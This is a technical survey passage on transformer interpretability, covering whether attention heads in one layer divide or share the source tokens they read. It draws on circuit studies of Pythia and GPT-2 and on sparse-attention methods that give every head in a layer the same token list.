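To complete "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", a model needs both the subject, "The Colosseum", and the relation, "is in the country of". Changing the subject to "The Taj Mahal" would change the answer from Italy to India, and changing "country" to "city" in the original prompt would change it to Rome. Chughtai and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8b on 106 prompts like this, covering ten relations. They looked at what heads write at the last token, so all the heads have the same destination token.

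Their main tool was attribution by source token, which splits a head's effect on the correct answer's score by the tokens it reads. They averaged the contributions from the subject and from the relation over all prompts with the same relation and sorted the heads by the ratio:

| Component | Condition | Share of the ten strongest heads | Share of the answer's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject heads | The subject contributes over 10 times as much as the relation | 37% | 18% |
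| Relation heads | The relation contributes over 10 times as much as the subject | 33% | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Neither | 30% | 27% |
| MLP layers | Not heads | – | 30% |

The last column leaves out several components that lowered the score.

Subject heads promote facts about the subject regardless of the question. For example, one of them raises the score of "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads promote many answers of the right kind, almost regardless of the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different subjects, average performance hardly changed.

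### How the contributions add up to Italy

The model needs both kinds of information to pick the right answer. Among the candidate answers that Chughtai and colleagues checked for the Colosseum prompt, Italy came first, Albania second and Rome third. Only Italy gets support from both parts of the prompt, since Albania has no link to the Colosseum and Rome isn't a country. In the pair puzzle, the answer for 3-4 likewise came first because it was the only one that both heads raised.

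A mixed head adds support of both kinds by itself. These are the contributions of two such heads to the score of "Italy":

| Head | From the subject | From the relation | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 23, head 22 | 0.960 | 0.304 | 3.2 |
| Layer 26, head 8 | 0.963 | 0.109 | 8.8 |

The head in layer 26 is close to the threshold. When the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the head's ratio for "France" is about 21, so it would count as a subject head if judged on that prompt alone. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

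They also blocked each group's direct effect on the output. On the country prompts, the loss rose from 0.51 to about 1.8 when they blocked the subject heads, 2.4 for the mixed heads and 4.1 for the relation heads. The model therefore relies on all three groups, even though their contributions overlap.

### Is this token division?

Each part of the prompt has heads that read it, but there is no sign that heads avoid reading the same part as one another. On the country prompts, the ten strongest heads were four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads, which read both parts. Among the six heads that keep to one part, 7 of the 15 possible pairs read the same part. If each of the six chose a part at random with equal odds, the average would be 7.5 pairs, and an even split would give 6. On the sport prompts, seven of the ten strongest heads were mixed.

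The conjecture is also about heads in the same layer, but these heads are spread over many layers. In Chughtai and colleagues' list, the three leading relation heads are in layers 13, 14 and 18, the three leading subject heads are in layers 17, 17 and 21, and the three leading mixed heads are in layers 22, 23 and 26. Only the two heads in layer 17 share a layer, and both read the subject.

The heads also don't seem to adjust to each other. A subject head that reads the subject regardless of the question follows a fixed rule, which is functional specialisation. Chughtai and colleagues did find a few subject heads whose attention depended on the question, such as one in layer 17 that attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. All the examples involved facts about countries.

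Even the two sources are not fully separate, because earlier heads copy information about the subject into the relation's tokens. To measure this, Chughtai and colleagues stopped all but the last of the relation tokens from reading the subject. They then ranked words by how strongly mixed heads supported them through the relation alone. For the Colosseum prompt and the head in layer 23, "Italy" fell from first to sixteenth. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the correct answer's rank fell in eleven, stayed the same in four and rose in three.

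The effect was clearer in the larger Pythia-6.9b. One of its heads attended only to the relation but still supported "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head supported the same set of sports for every player, so its information about the player had come through the relation tokens.

### Two names, read in sequence

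The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this with its 12 layers of 12 heads. The answer depends on all three names, since changing the second "John" to "Mary" would make "John" the right answer. The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", heads in layers 0 to 6 detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
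2. At the final "to", four heads in layers 7 and 8 read the second "John" and collect this information.
3. Also at the final "to", three heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to avoid both mentions of "John". They read "Mary" and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers.

Different heads therefore read "John" and "Mary" at the same destination, and what the later heads read depends on the earlier heads' output. When Wang and colleagues disrupted the signal from the four heads in layers 7 and 8, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The heads can coordinate this way only because the name movers are in later layers, since heads in the same layer can't send each other such a signal.

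Within a layer, the main heads double up. Here 7.3 means head 3 of layer 7:

| Layer | Main heads at the final "to" | Token they mostly read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7.3 and 7.9 | Second "John" |
| 8 | 8.6 and 8.10 | Second "John" |
| 9 | 9.6 and 9.9 | "Mary" |
| 10 | 10.0 and 10.7 | "Mary" |

Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" but lowers its score, while head 10.0 raises it. Wang and colleagues suggest that such negative heads may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as a text that puts the Colosseum in Spain. The strongest heads mostly attended to the answer stated in the prompt, whether they favoured that answer or the one the model remembered.

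Two heads can also divide the work while reading the same tokens. In the one-layer name model of *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, one head writes roughly the sum of the two names and the other writes roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one. If *c* and *w* are the directions for the correct and the wrong name, the total is

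$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

so the wrong name cancels. The second head attended to two name tokens at once, and which two depended on the order of the names. The division here is in the OV circuits, and it requires both heads to have information about both names.

Two heads in the same layer can also read the same token when only one token is needed. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models settle the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". In the tiny model Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 learned to read "marinated" from the position of "lamb" at about the time the model learned to distinguish the word's meanings. Disabling such heads made the model worse at distinguishing them.

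The name circuit may also leave out some needed tokens. Wang and colleagues measured how much higher "Mary" scores than "John". As Chughtai and colleagues point out, anything that raises both names equally cancels out. Words such as "gave" and "to" show that a name should come next, and some heads presumably read them, but this measure can't detect those heads. The duplication among the name readers is well established, but no one has tested whether the heads in the circuit cover the whole sentence.

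### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5 per cent, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had made up for the loss, and the researchers classed the eight with the largest effect as backup heads.

These eight heads normally matter little, and before the removal they varied more than the name movers in which names they read. Four mostly read "Mary", two read "Mary" and the first "John" about equally, and one preferred the first "John". The last read the second "John" and lowered the score for "John".

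Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9, so they can't have been affected by the removal of other heads in layers 9 and 10. Their own output stays the same, so their measured effect can change only through later processing, such as the normalization before the model's output. The other six, in layers 10 and 11, can change what they read when heads in earlier layers are removed.

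This redundancy weakens the argument that it is wasteful for several heads to read the same token. With 144 heads and three name tokens, several heads can read "Mary" without leaving "John" unread. The circuit is evidence against the idea that only one head reads each needed token, but we can't infer from it what would happen if there were more needed tokens than available heads.

The duplicates may also be less redundant than they look. Wang and colleagues note that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, and that parts are more likely to look redundant on a narrow set of prompts. Two heads that both read "Mary" here might read different tokens in other text. The researchers suggest that the backup heads instead result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and so favours models that can work without them.

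*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examines the same task in versions of the Pythia models saved during training. It suggests that several heads can read the same token before the heads together cover all the tokens the task needs. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name above the wrong one only 32 per cent of the time, and a set of its heads was copying "John" from the first mention. When the researchers replaced the information these heads took from that position with another name's, the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name.

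In the finished model, one head lowers the score of the repeated name. At step 2,000, it gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second "John". Its attention to that token grew as the model recovered, and putting the finished head into the early versions of three models produced 35 to 68 per cent of their eventual improvement. This fits the idea that training corrects errors that arise when no head properly uses a needed token. But this head helps by lowering the wrong name's score, and the study doesn't show that the copying heads moved to other tokens.

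### Retrieval heads

When a model quotes a fact from a long document, a small set of heads does most of the copying. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model was writing. Only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads copied more than a tenth of the hidden sentence's tokens.

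Some of these heads copied only parts of the hidden sentence. One such sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, and some weaker heads were active only on the sandwich or only on the park. The strongest heads copied from the hidden sentence in every test. When Wu and colleagues disabled them, the models began to return incomplete answers, for example with the sandwich but not the park.

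The model writes the words one at a time, so the heads that copy "sandwich" and "Dolores" do so at different destinations. Each destination has only one token to copy, so this isn't token division, although it looks like it.

The definition of copying also makes it impossible to observe division at a single step. A head counts as copying only if it attends most to the word the model is writing, so all the heads that count at that step read the same word. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found an average of about 13 such heads per step in Llama-3.1-8B, which is heavy duplication, although the heads are not necessarily in the same layer.

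The set of copying heads changes quickly from step to step. Of the heads copying at either of two neighbouring steps, only about 28 per cent were copying at both, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at some point. Lin and colleagues also disabled the active heads at each step. Other heads then started copying, as in GPT-2, but this time they couldn't make up for the loss. Disabling 20 heads was enough to cut accuracy from 100 per cent to zero.

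Questions that require several facts would be a better test. Lin and colleagues used such questions from the HotpotQA dataset and again found that different heads were active at different steps. But they scored each head by its attention to all the supporting facts together, so two heads that read different facts would get the same scores as two heads that both read the first.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, came close to measuring whether different heads fetch different facts. They calculated how much attention each head gave to each relevant document while the model read the question, then summed over the documents to choose the best heads. Only 8 of the top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were also among the top 32 copying heads. Keeping the documents separate would show which head reads which fact, although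 they also averaged over all the words of the question, which combines the attention from many destination tokens.

One head can attend to the same fact from different parts of a question. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) examines a head in layer 23 on questions that need a linking clue to get from one fact to the next. In two examples, the head attended to the same clue from several words of the question, even when the text contained other names of the same type. These examples don't show that heads divide the facts among themselves, because they cover only one head, and division would also require another head in that layer to read the other fact.

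### Operands, facts and variables

No circuit study so far seems to test directly whether heads divide the needed tokens among themselves, by recording which needed token each head in a layer reads and comparing the result with chance. Several recent studies do use prompts with more than one needed token.

In arithmetic, the answer depends on both operands. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) locates the layer where information about each operand first reaches the final token. In one subtraction case, the second operand began to arrive in layer 17 and the first in layer 19. In other cases, both arrived in the same layer, such as layer 28 or layer 39. Those cases meet the conjecture's condition that the model needs both tokens at the same layer and destination. But the measurements are for whole layers, so one head could have fetched both operands, or two heads could have fetched one each.

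*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) examines, after each attention layer, the model's best guess at the next token. Each of the two operands appeared as the best guess in 45 to 49 per cent of queries, and in 64 per cent of cases only one appeared. The study suggests that the model may need to attend explicitly to only one operand, with the other represented less directly.

The 64 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If the operands appeared independently of each other, exactly one would appear in about 50 per cent of all queries, or about 69 per cent of the queries where either appeared. Each layer also has only one best guess. If two heads in a layer fetched both operands, at most one operand could appear as that guess, so the method would miss the arrangement that the conjecture predicts.

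*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) finds units that each fetch certain operands in prompts such as "36 + 62 =". These units come from a decomposition of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and aren't the model's own heads.

On logic problems, researchers have found that heads divide the work by function. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes early heads that read the commas between statements, middle-layer heads that pass information on, and later heads that look up whether each statement is true or false. The study treats the later heads as one group, so it doesn't show whether different heads look up different statements.

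A model also needs to read several tokens when a question has several answers. To name a third city in France after "Paris" and "Lyon", it must use "France" to find candidates and the earlier answers to avoid repeating them. If separate heads did these two jobs, the heads that promote answers should differ from the heads that suppress them. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that heads that promote answers more often also tend to suppress them more often. This counts against a clean split, but the study classified heads by what they write, not by which tokens they read. Attributing the heads' outputs to source tokens could show whether the promotion comes from the country and the suppression from the earlier cities.

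The closest match to token division is in a transformer trained on synthetic arithmetic, which *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes. Its first layer has to identify the variables in an equation, and different heads read different ones:

| Variable | Heads in the first layer that read it |
| --- | --- |
| First | 4 and 8 |
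| Second | 5 and 12 |
| Third | 3, 7, 11 and 14 |

Heads in the second layer then fetch the variables' values. The eight heads in the table are in the same layer and do the same job, but they read different tokens, and together they read every variable. This differs from ordinary functional specialisation, in which heads do different jobs.

The heads don clearly avoid duplication, though. Eight pairs of heads share a variable. The lowest possible number is 7, and the average would be 9.3 if each head picked a variable at random. Random picks would also cover all three variables 88 per cent of the time. The equations also have a regular format, so each head can keep to one variable by following a fixed rule. This is harder in ordinary text, where the needed tokens vary in number and position.

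## Do the heads of one layer attend to the same tokens?

Circuit studies follow a few heads at a time, while research on faster attention compares all the heads of a layer because it looks for tokens that a model can skip. In ordinary attention, every destination scores every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Sparse attention reduces the work by choosing a list of promising source tokens for each destination and ignoring the rest. Choosing a separate list for every head takes a lot of computation, so several research groups have tried giving all the heads of a layer the same list.

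If a model works as well with a shared list of tokens as without it, its heads may already have been reading the same tokens. That would be evidence against the idea that heads divide tokens among themselves. The strength of this evidence depends on the list's length and contents.

### One ranking for 32 heads

*ProxyAttn* makes the most direct comparison. In a prompt of about 8,000 tokens with one hidden fact, it took the 1,024 tokens that one head of Llama-3.1-8B attended to most from a given position and added up the attention that another head in the same layer gave them. The totals were very high in every layer except the first, where heads spread their attention widely. The heads ranked tokens similarly and differed mainly in how concentrated their attention was. Some gave nearly all of it to the top-ranked tokens, while others also gave weight to tokens much lower in the ranking.

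The speed-up method built on this finding averages the queries of all the heads, averages their keys, and computes a single set of attention scores. These scores rank blocks of the context. Each head then attends only to the highest-ranked blocks, taking as many as it needs to cover about 90 or 95 per cent of its usual attention. This restriction applies while the model processes the prompt, but every head can attend to the whole context when the model writes the answer.

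RULER, a benchmark of artificial tasks on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, gave these average scores:

| Model | Rankings per layer | Attention skipped | Score | Score with full attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 69% | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 80% | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 61% | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 74% | 87.0 | 87.9 |

So one averaged head could stand in for all 32 in Llama with no loss on average. But Llama's score fell from 55.2 to 44.8 on a harder task from another benchmark, where the model must find one value in a long list of keys and values. Three other methods that do not average across heads scored between 22.8 and 43.0 on the same task, so it isn't clear that sharing caused the drop.

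It is surprising that the averaging works at all. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 sets of queries and 8 sets of keys per layer, so the shared score of token *j* is

$$\bar q \cdot \bar k_j = \frac{1}{32 \cdot 8}\sum_{g=1}^{32}\sum_{h=1}^{8} q_g \cdot k_{h,j}$$

apart from the usual scaling. Of these 256 products, the model itself only ever uses 32, because each head compares its queries with one set of keys. If one head's own product for a token rises by 20 and nothing else changes, the shared score rises by less than 0.1. The ranking should therefore favour tokens that suit many heads and tend to miss a token that only one head is looking for.

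Either few tokens matter to only one head, or the lists are long enough to include those tokens anyway. The lists are certainly long. On prompts of 128,000 tokens, the method still computed about 16 per cent of Llama's attention, so the list for a destination token near the end would contain roughly 20,000 tokens.

### One list during long reasoning

In *Less Is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined much shorter lists, made while the model was writing. They gave Qwen3-8B problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, which it solves by writing about 15,000 tokens of reasoning. At the 20,000th token of one such text, they marked the roughly 4,000 tokens that each of the 32 heads in layer 4 attended to most. The picture shows large regions that all the heads share, especially the most recent tokens.

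The method merges the tokens each head ranks highest into one ranked list, with a quarter of the places reserved for the most recent tokens. All heads use this list in the layer after the selection and in many later layers. An earlier method gives each head its own list, and the table compares the two methods on the 2024 problems. With full attention, the model solved 74.5 per cent of them.

| Tokens on the list | Solved with a list for each head | Solved with one shared list |
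| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| 4,000 | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| 6,000 | 71.3% | 76.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the importance of a token is a global property and does not depend on the head. The shared list's advantage over separate lists is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because both methods choose tokens in a few layers and reuse the choice in later ones. Head 5 of layer 12 has no special connection with head 5 of layer 20, so its list is a poor guide to which tokens the later head will attend to. A list pooled from 32 heads is a safer guess. When Yang and colleagues chose tokens afresh in every layer, methods without a common list for the whole layer captured about as much of the heads' attention as the shared list did. The shared list also captured less of the heads' attention without places reserved for recent tokens.

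Merging also differs from averaging because a token can get onto the merged list if a few heads ranked it very high, even if the others ranked it low. Each head then computes its own attention weights over the list, so 32 heads could share one list and each put its weight on a different token.

### What a shared list can rule out

A shared list limits which tokens the heads in a layer can read, but different heads can still read different tokens from it. If a model does well with such a list, the list must hold every token that any head needs. That is a real constraint when the list is short. But a list of 1,024 tokens easily holds five needed tokens, whether every head reads all five or each head reads a different one.

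The tightest limit on how far heads could divide the tokens comes from Yang and colleagues' tests with one fact hidden in a long text. On 100,000 tokens, a version of Llama-3-8B found the fact 98 per cent of the time when its heads shared a list of 32 tokens, and every time when they shared 64. A quarter of each list went to recent tokens, so with the shorter list the 32 heads shared about two dozen others. This rules out the possibility that dozens of heads each need their own part of the text. But a few layers, including those that draw up the list, could still attend to the whole text. Finding one fact also requires only a handful of neighbouring tokens, so the test does not show what the heads would do with five facts in five places.

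The high overlap in *ProxyAttn* should also be compared with chance. A random list of 1,024 out of 8,192 tokens would capture 12.5 per cent of another head's attention on average. For the reasoning texts, two random lists of 4,000 tokens would share 20 per cent of their tokens if drawn from 20,000, and 40 per cent at the 10,000th token. The observed overlap is evidently higher than that, at least in Llama, but factors other than chance also produce overlap.

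Sinks and recent tokens take up much of any head's attention, whatever its function. Going by the shares in Oskin's survey of Mistral-7B, sinks and the last 65 tokens together receive about 80 per cent of the average attention in that model. Two heads could both attend to all of those tokens without overlapping at all on the names, numbers or verbs that a prediction depends on.

*ProxyAttn* repeats the comparison with sinks removed and still finds substantial overlap. However, the comparison still includes recent tokens, and the prompt contains only one fact to find, so heads that all attend to it are not neglecting other useful facts.

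Adding up attention weight also hides differences in which tokens receive less weight. Suppose two heads each put 70 per cent of their weight on the same 100 tokens and 20 per cent on 924 tokens of their own, and spread the last 10 per cent over everything else. Their top-1,024 lists have only 100 tokens in common, fewer than the 128 that two random lists would share. Yet the overlap score is above 70 per cent, because the 100 shared tokens carry most of the weight.

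### Where heads disagree

This helps explain an apparent contradiction between findings about the same model. In *Token Sparse Attention*, Jo, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that different heads in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B rank the tokens in clearly different orders, and they therefore argue against forcing all heads to use one set of tokens. Both descriptions of the heads can be correct, because a ranking counts the 500th token as much as the first, whereas a sum of attention weights depends mostly on the top few.

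In Jo and colleagues' own method, each head drops a different set of tokens. On RULER, the model scored 87.02 with this method in half of its layers and 87.01 without it. Dropping different tokens in each head therefore didn't lower the score, but dropping the same tokens in every head barely lowers it either, so average benchmark scores can't show which description of the heads is better. The method also removes only the least important tokens, which together account for an estimated 0.5 per cent of the layer's attention.

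Jo and colleagues also found that the top 1 per cent of tokens in one layer overlapped moderately with the top 1 per cent in the next layer, and much less with those in distant layers. A head in a later layer may therefore attend to a token that no head attended to in an earlier one.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *QASparse*, measured how the overlap between heads' lists of top-ranked tokens changes as the lists get longer. Heads share many of their top-ranked tokens, but the shared fraction falls as the lists grow. Chance alone would make it rise, since two random lists of 1,024 out of 8,192 tokens would share about an eighth of their tokens, and two lists of 4,096 would share about half. Agreement beyond chance therefore falls even faster than the measured overlap. This would happen if heads agreed on a core of attention sinks, recent words and a few prominent tokens but differed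 on the rest. It would also happen if the lower ranks were mostly noise.

A further test by Chen and colleagues bears more closely on needed tokens. They usually let the last two blocks of the prompt, 256 tokens in all, attend to everything. In RULER these tokens include the question, so many of the lookups for the answer start there. They then removed this exception for three methods on Llama-3.1-8B:

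| How the method chooses tokens | Score with the exception | Score without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separately for each head | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| One ranking for all heads | 88.7 | 81.3 |
| One ranking, but each head votes on borderline blocks | 89.2 | 84.7 |

The single ranking lost 7.4 points, voting among heads reduced the loss to 4.5, and choosing tokens separately for each head lost nothing. A common ranking is good enough for most of the prompt, but at the destinations where the model looks up specific facts, it seems to leave out tokens that particular heads need. The three methods also differ in other respects, such as how they decide the length of each list, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a ranking. It is still the best evidence in this group of studies that heads need different tokens at those destinations.

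A smaller sign that each head's order of preference differs from the shared order comes from how Chen and colleagues set the length of each head's list. They can count the blocks the head needs to reach 95 per cent of its attention in either order. If the two orders were the same, the choice would make no difference. Counting in the head's own order and then selecting in the shared order lowered the average score from 89.2 to 88.0, because the lists came out too short.

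Using more rankings per layer helped only slightly when the end of the prompt could attend to everything. The method from *ProxyAttn* scored 88.7 on Llama with one ranking, 89.2 with two, and 89.4 with either four or eight. Either the heads' differences elsewhere in the prompt have little effect on the answer, or the lists are long enough to include the tokens that different heads need.

### A needle that few heads look for

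*Lost in a Few Heads* (Zhang and Chen, November 2026) traced such losses to individual heads. It mainly studies a family of models built on MiniCPM4-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. The heads in each layer form two groups of 16, and the heads in a group share the same keys, values and list. The list consists of whole blocks of 64 tokens. At each destination, a group can attend to 96 blocks, or about 6,000 tokens.

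The test text is made up entirely of lines that pair a random key with a random value, and the model has to return the value for one key. Zhang and Chen call the line it needs the needle. They gave some groups full attention over the 32,000-token prompt and left the others with their usual lists:

| Groups with full attention | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 63.1% |
| Three groups, in layers 9, 16 and 22 | 96.0% |
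| The other 61 groups | 65.2% |
| All 64 groups | 97.8% |

Nearly all of the loss came from three groups whose lists left out the needle. Giving three randomly chosen groups full attention made no difference. The heads are therefore far from interchangeable, although other groups also attended to the needle, and their lists already contained it.

In the groups in layers 9 and 16, only a few of the 16 heads sharing each list gave much attention to the needle's block, which the answer depended on. Zhang and Chen then built a better list of the same length for each group by adding up the exact attention of its 16 heads. With this list used at the question and the answer, the model got 95.3 per cent right. A shared list can therefore work very well even when most of the heads that share it don't read the needed token, so its success doesn't prove that the heads read the same tokens.

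The original lists failed mainly because the model saves time by scoring stretches of 32 tokens by their average key, which dilutes a single important one. Suppose one token in a 64-token block scores 8 and the rest score 0, while every token in a rival block scores 0.5. After the exponential, the first block totals about 3,044 and the rival about 106, so the first should receive about 29 times as much attention. But the average score of the stretch containing the high-scoring token is 8/32, or 0.25, which is lower than the rival's 0.5, so the model selects the wrong block.

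If the needle's score exceeds its neighbours' by Δ and the scores of all the rival block's tokens are raised by δ, exact attention ranks the needle's block first whenever Δ > δ + ln 64. Averaging over 32 tokens ranks the rival first whenever Δ < 32δ, so it misses any needle whose Δ lies between these two limits.

Most of the misses happened because averaging over neighbouring tokens lost the needle. Averaging would do this even if every head attended to the needle, so these misses are not evidence for or against disagreement between heads. In the remaining misses, other blocks scored higher than the needle's block when the model added up the scores of the 16 heads. These misses are direct evidence that heads in one group attend to different parts of the text.

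How concentrated the losses are depends on the selection method. With another method on Qwen3-8B, giving full attention to 18 of 288 groups raised accuracy from 29.8 to 97.7 per cent, while giving it to 18 random groups raised accuracy only to 31.4 per cent. With MoBA, which averages over longer stretches, the losses were spread over hundreds of heads. In one MoBA model, Zhang and Chen had to restore full attention to 513 of 1,152 heads to recover most of the loss.

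Which heads are critical also depends on the task. When the model had to find the most common words in a text, letting the same three groups use full attention lowered its score from 45.5 to 33.9. Giving a better list to each of 16 groups chosen on that task raised the score to 51.4. The 16 included the original three, but better lists for those three alone had made no difference. Finding one line and summarising a whole text evidently rely on different sets of heads, a form of functional specialisation.

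### Shared lists in DeepSeek's models

In DeepSeek-V3.2, a released model, all the heads of a layer attend only to a shared selection of tokens. For each destination token, a small added component called an indexer scores every earlier token separately and picks 2,048 of them, which is about 1.6 per cent of a 128,000-token prompt.

Making the heads share 2,048 selected tokens did not noticeably lower accuracy in Zhang and Chen's test. With this restriction, DeepSeek-V3.2 found the right value every time at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. When it could attend to every token, it scored 100, 100 and 98 per cent. LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse, which has the same restriction, scored 99.4 per cent at 32,000 tokens with it and 99.5 per cent without it.

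These results are more informative than those from models that had a shared list imposed on them afterwards, because this model normally works with a shared list. They show that a capable model doesn't need a separate selection for each head, at least for finding one line among thousands of similar ones. But the list holds 2,048 tokens, so a hundred heads could each read 20 tokens that no other head reads. There is also a reason for the indexer to include tokens that only some heads use, since leaving out a needed token would make the prediction worse. Zhang and Chen's task has only one needed line, so it can't show how the heads would divide several.

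To test whether heads divide the selected tokens among themselves, researchers could plant several needed facts, check that the indexer had selected all of them, and record which heads in a layer took information from which fact. Sinks, recent tokens and irrelevant text would then no longer inflate the overlap, and researchers could compare how often heads read the same fact with how often this would happen by chance.

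### Reading the same tokens and copying different things

Two heads with identical attention weights can still have different effects, because their OV circuits can copy different information from the same token. The OV circuits of the subject heads in Pythia-2.8b do this.

OV circuits can divide tokens between heads even when the heads attend to the same ones. Suppose a prediction needs a name and a number, and two heads each put half their weight on the name and half on the number. If the first head's OV circuit copies names but almost entirely discards numbers, and the second does the reverse, then each head supplies nearly all the information about one token. This is less efficient than each head attending to one token, because half of each head's weight is wasted. The heads' attention weights would overlap completely, but measuring what each head contributes from each token would reveal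 the division. Overlapping attention is therefore evidence against division by QK circuits, which is what the conjecture describes, but not against division by OV circuits.

*HydraHead* found that the heads within most layers of Qwen3-1.7B have nearly perpendicular outputs. It also measured how much each head raised the score of the correct answer when the model had to find a fact in a long text. In a given layer, a few heads raised it substantially, while many had almost no effect. The heads with substantial effects were mostly in the deeper layers. If this model's heads overlap in attention as much as Llama's, most of them must attend to much the same tokens without adding to the answer directly.

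To test whether the model depended on particular heads, *HydraHead* replaced the answer in the prompt with another of the same length and type, and saved each head's output. It then inserted one head's saved output into a run on the original prompt, keeping the outputs of later attention layers fixed so that they couldn't compensate. The drop in the correct answer's lead showed how much the head mattered. A second test measured how much earlier heads contributed through their influence on these heads. Tracing that influence back took only about two rounds, which suggests that the model needs few successive steps to retrieve a fact.

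One redesigned version of the model kept ordinary attention in the top-ranked quarter of heads and gave the rest a more efficient mechanism that stores the text in a summary of fixed size. After retraining, it found single facts in texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens 98.7 per cent of the time. A version that kept ordinary attention in a fixed quarter of the heads in every layer did so 85.6 per cent of the time. On texts with several competing facts, the two versions scored 38.4 and 27.4 per cent respectively. If all heads read the same tokens and copied the same things, the choice of heads should not matter. However, the first version also kept ordinary attention in more heads in some layers than in others, so part of its advantage may come from choosing better layers.

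None of this shows what the inactive heads were doing. A head that adds nothing to the answer may be attending to the right fact but copying an irrelevant property of it, or it may be attending to a sink token. Only the first kind of head reads the same token as the active heads and copies something different.

Confusing what heads write with what they read also undermines Halevi and colleagues' claim about BERT, which is the most explicit claim that heads divide tokens. They based it on pairs of positions where a head's output vectors were similar. A head's output vector at a position represents what that position received, after the OV circuit, from all the tokens it attended to. If a token keeps appearing in the similar pairs, the head's output there resembles its outputs at many other positions, which doesn't show that the head reads that token.

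In their own attention maps, however, the heads in BERT's last layer have nearly the same attention weights. If these heads still produce different patterns of similarity among their outputs, the main difference between them must lie in their OV circuits. The heads would then read much the same tokens but copy different things from them.

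## Is one job spread over several heads?

Asking which head reads a token assumes that a single head does the reading. Suppose one head puts half its attention on a name and half on a number, while a second puts 0.1 on the name, 0.5 on the number and the rest on an attention sink. If the second head's OV circuit writes the exact opposite of the first's, the number cancels out and the layer passes on only the name, at a strength of 0.4. The two heads read the name together, through the difference between their attention weights. Both attend to the number at least as much as to the name, so a list of which head reads which token would misrepresent what the layer does.

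The general version of this idea is attention superposition, the hypothesis that one unit of attention behaviour is spread over several heads and that one head takes part in several units. If real models work this way, the units might divide the tokens neatly among themselves even though the heads seem not to. It is also possible that the heads divide the tokens while every unit reads all the tokens.

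### Skip-trigrams

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the idea with small one-layer models trained on skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together determine the next one. For example, if a 0 appeared earlier, then 4 follows 1 and 5 follows 2. A head that reads the 0 can't solve this, because its OV circuit copies the same thing from the 0 whether the destination is a 1 or a 2. A head that reads the current token can make the right answer more likely, but it also does so when there was no 0. When the patterns outnumbered the heads, the models encoded a single pattern across two or more heads. Anthropic therefore warned that studying a head in isolation could be misleading.

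At that point the researchers didn't know what algorithm the models were using. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave an answer for a simpler model, and it weakened the original claim. Two heads are enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams with no error at all:

| Context | First head | Second head | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 earlier, now 1 | Reads the 1, raises 4 | Reads the 0, writes nothing | 4 |
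| 0 earlier, now 2 | Reads the 2, raises 5 | Reads the 0, writes nothing | 5 |
| No 0, now 1 | Reads the 1, raises 4 | Reads the 1, lowers 4 | No preference |

The second head attends to some tokens over others, and to 0 above all. When a 0 is present, each head reads one of the two needed tokens, which is the clearest form of token division. As in the pair puzzle, measuring what each head copies would miss part of this, because the 0 affects the prediction only by drawing the second head's attention away from the current token.

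Trained models didn't separate the two roles so cleanly. Each head handled a subset of the skip-trigrams, which is a division of jobs because all the skip-trigrams start with the same token. Anthropic was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word for the example. Critics later raised the same doubt about the two-head pair puzzle.

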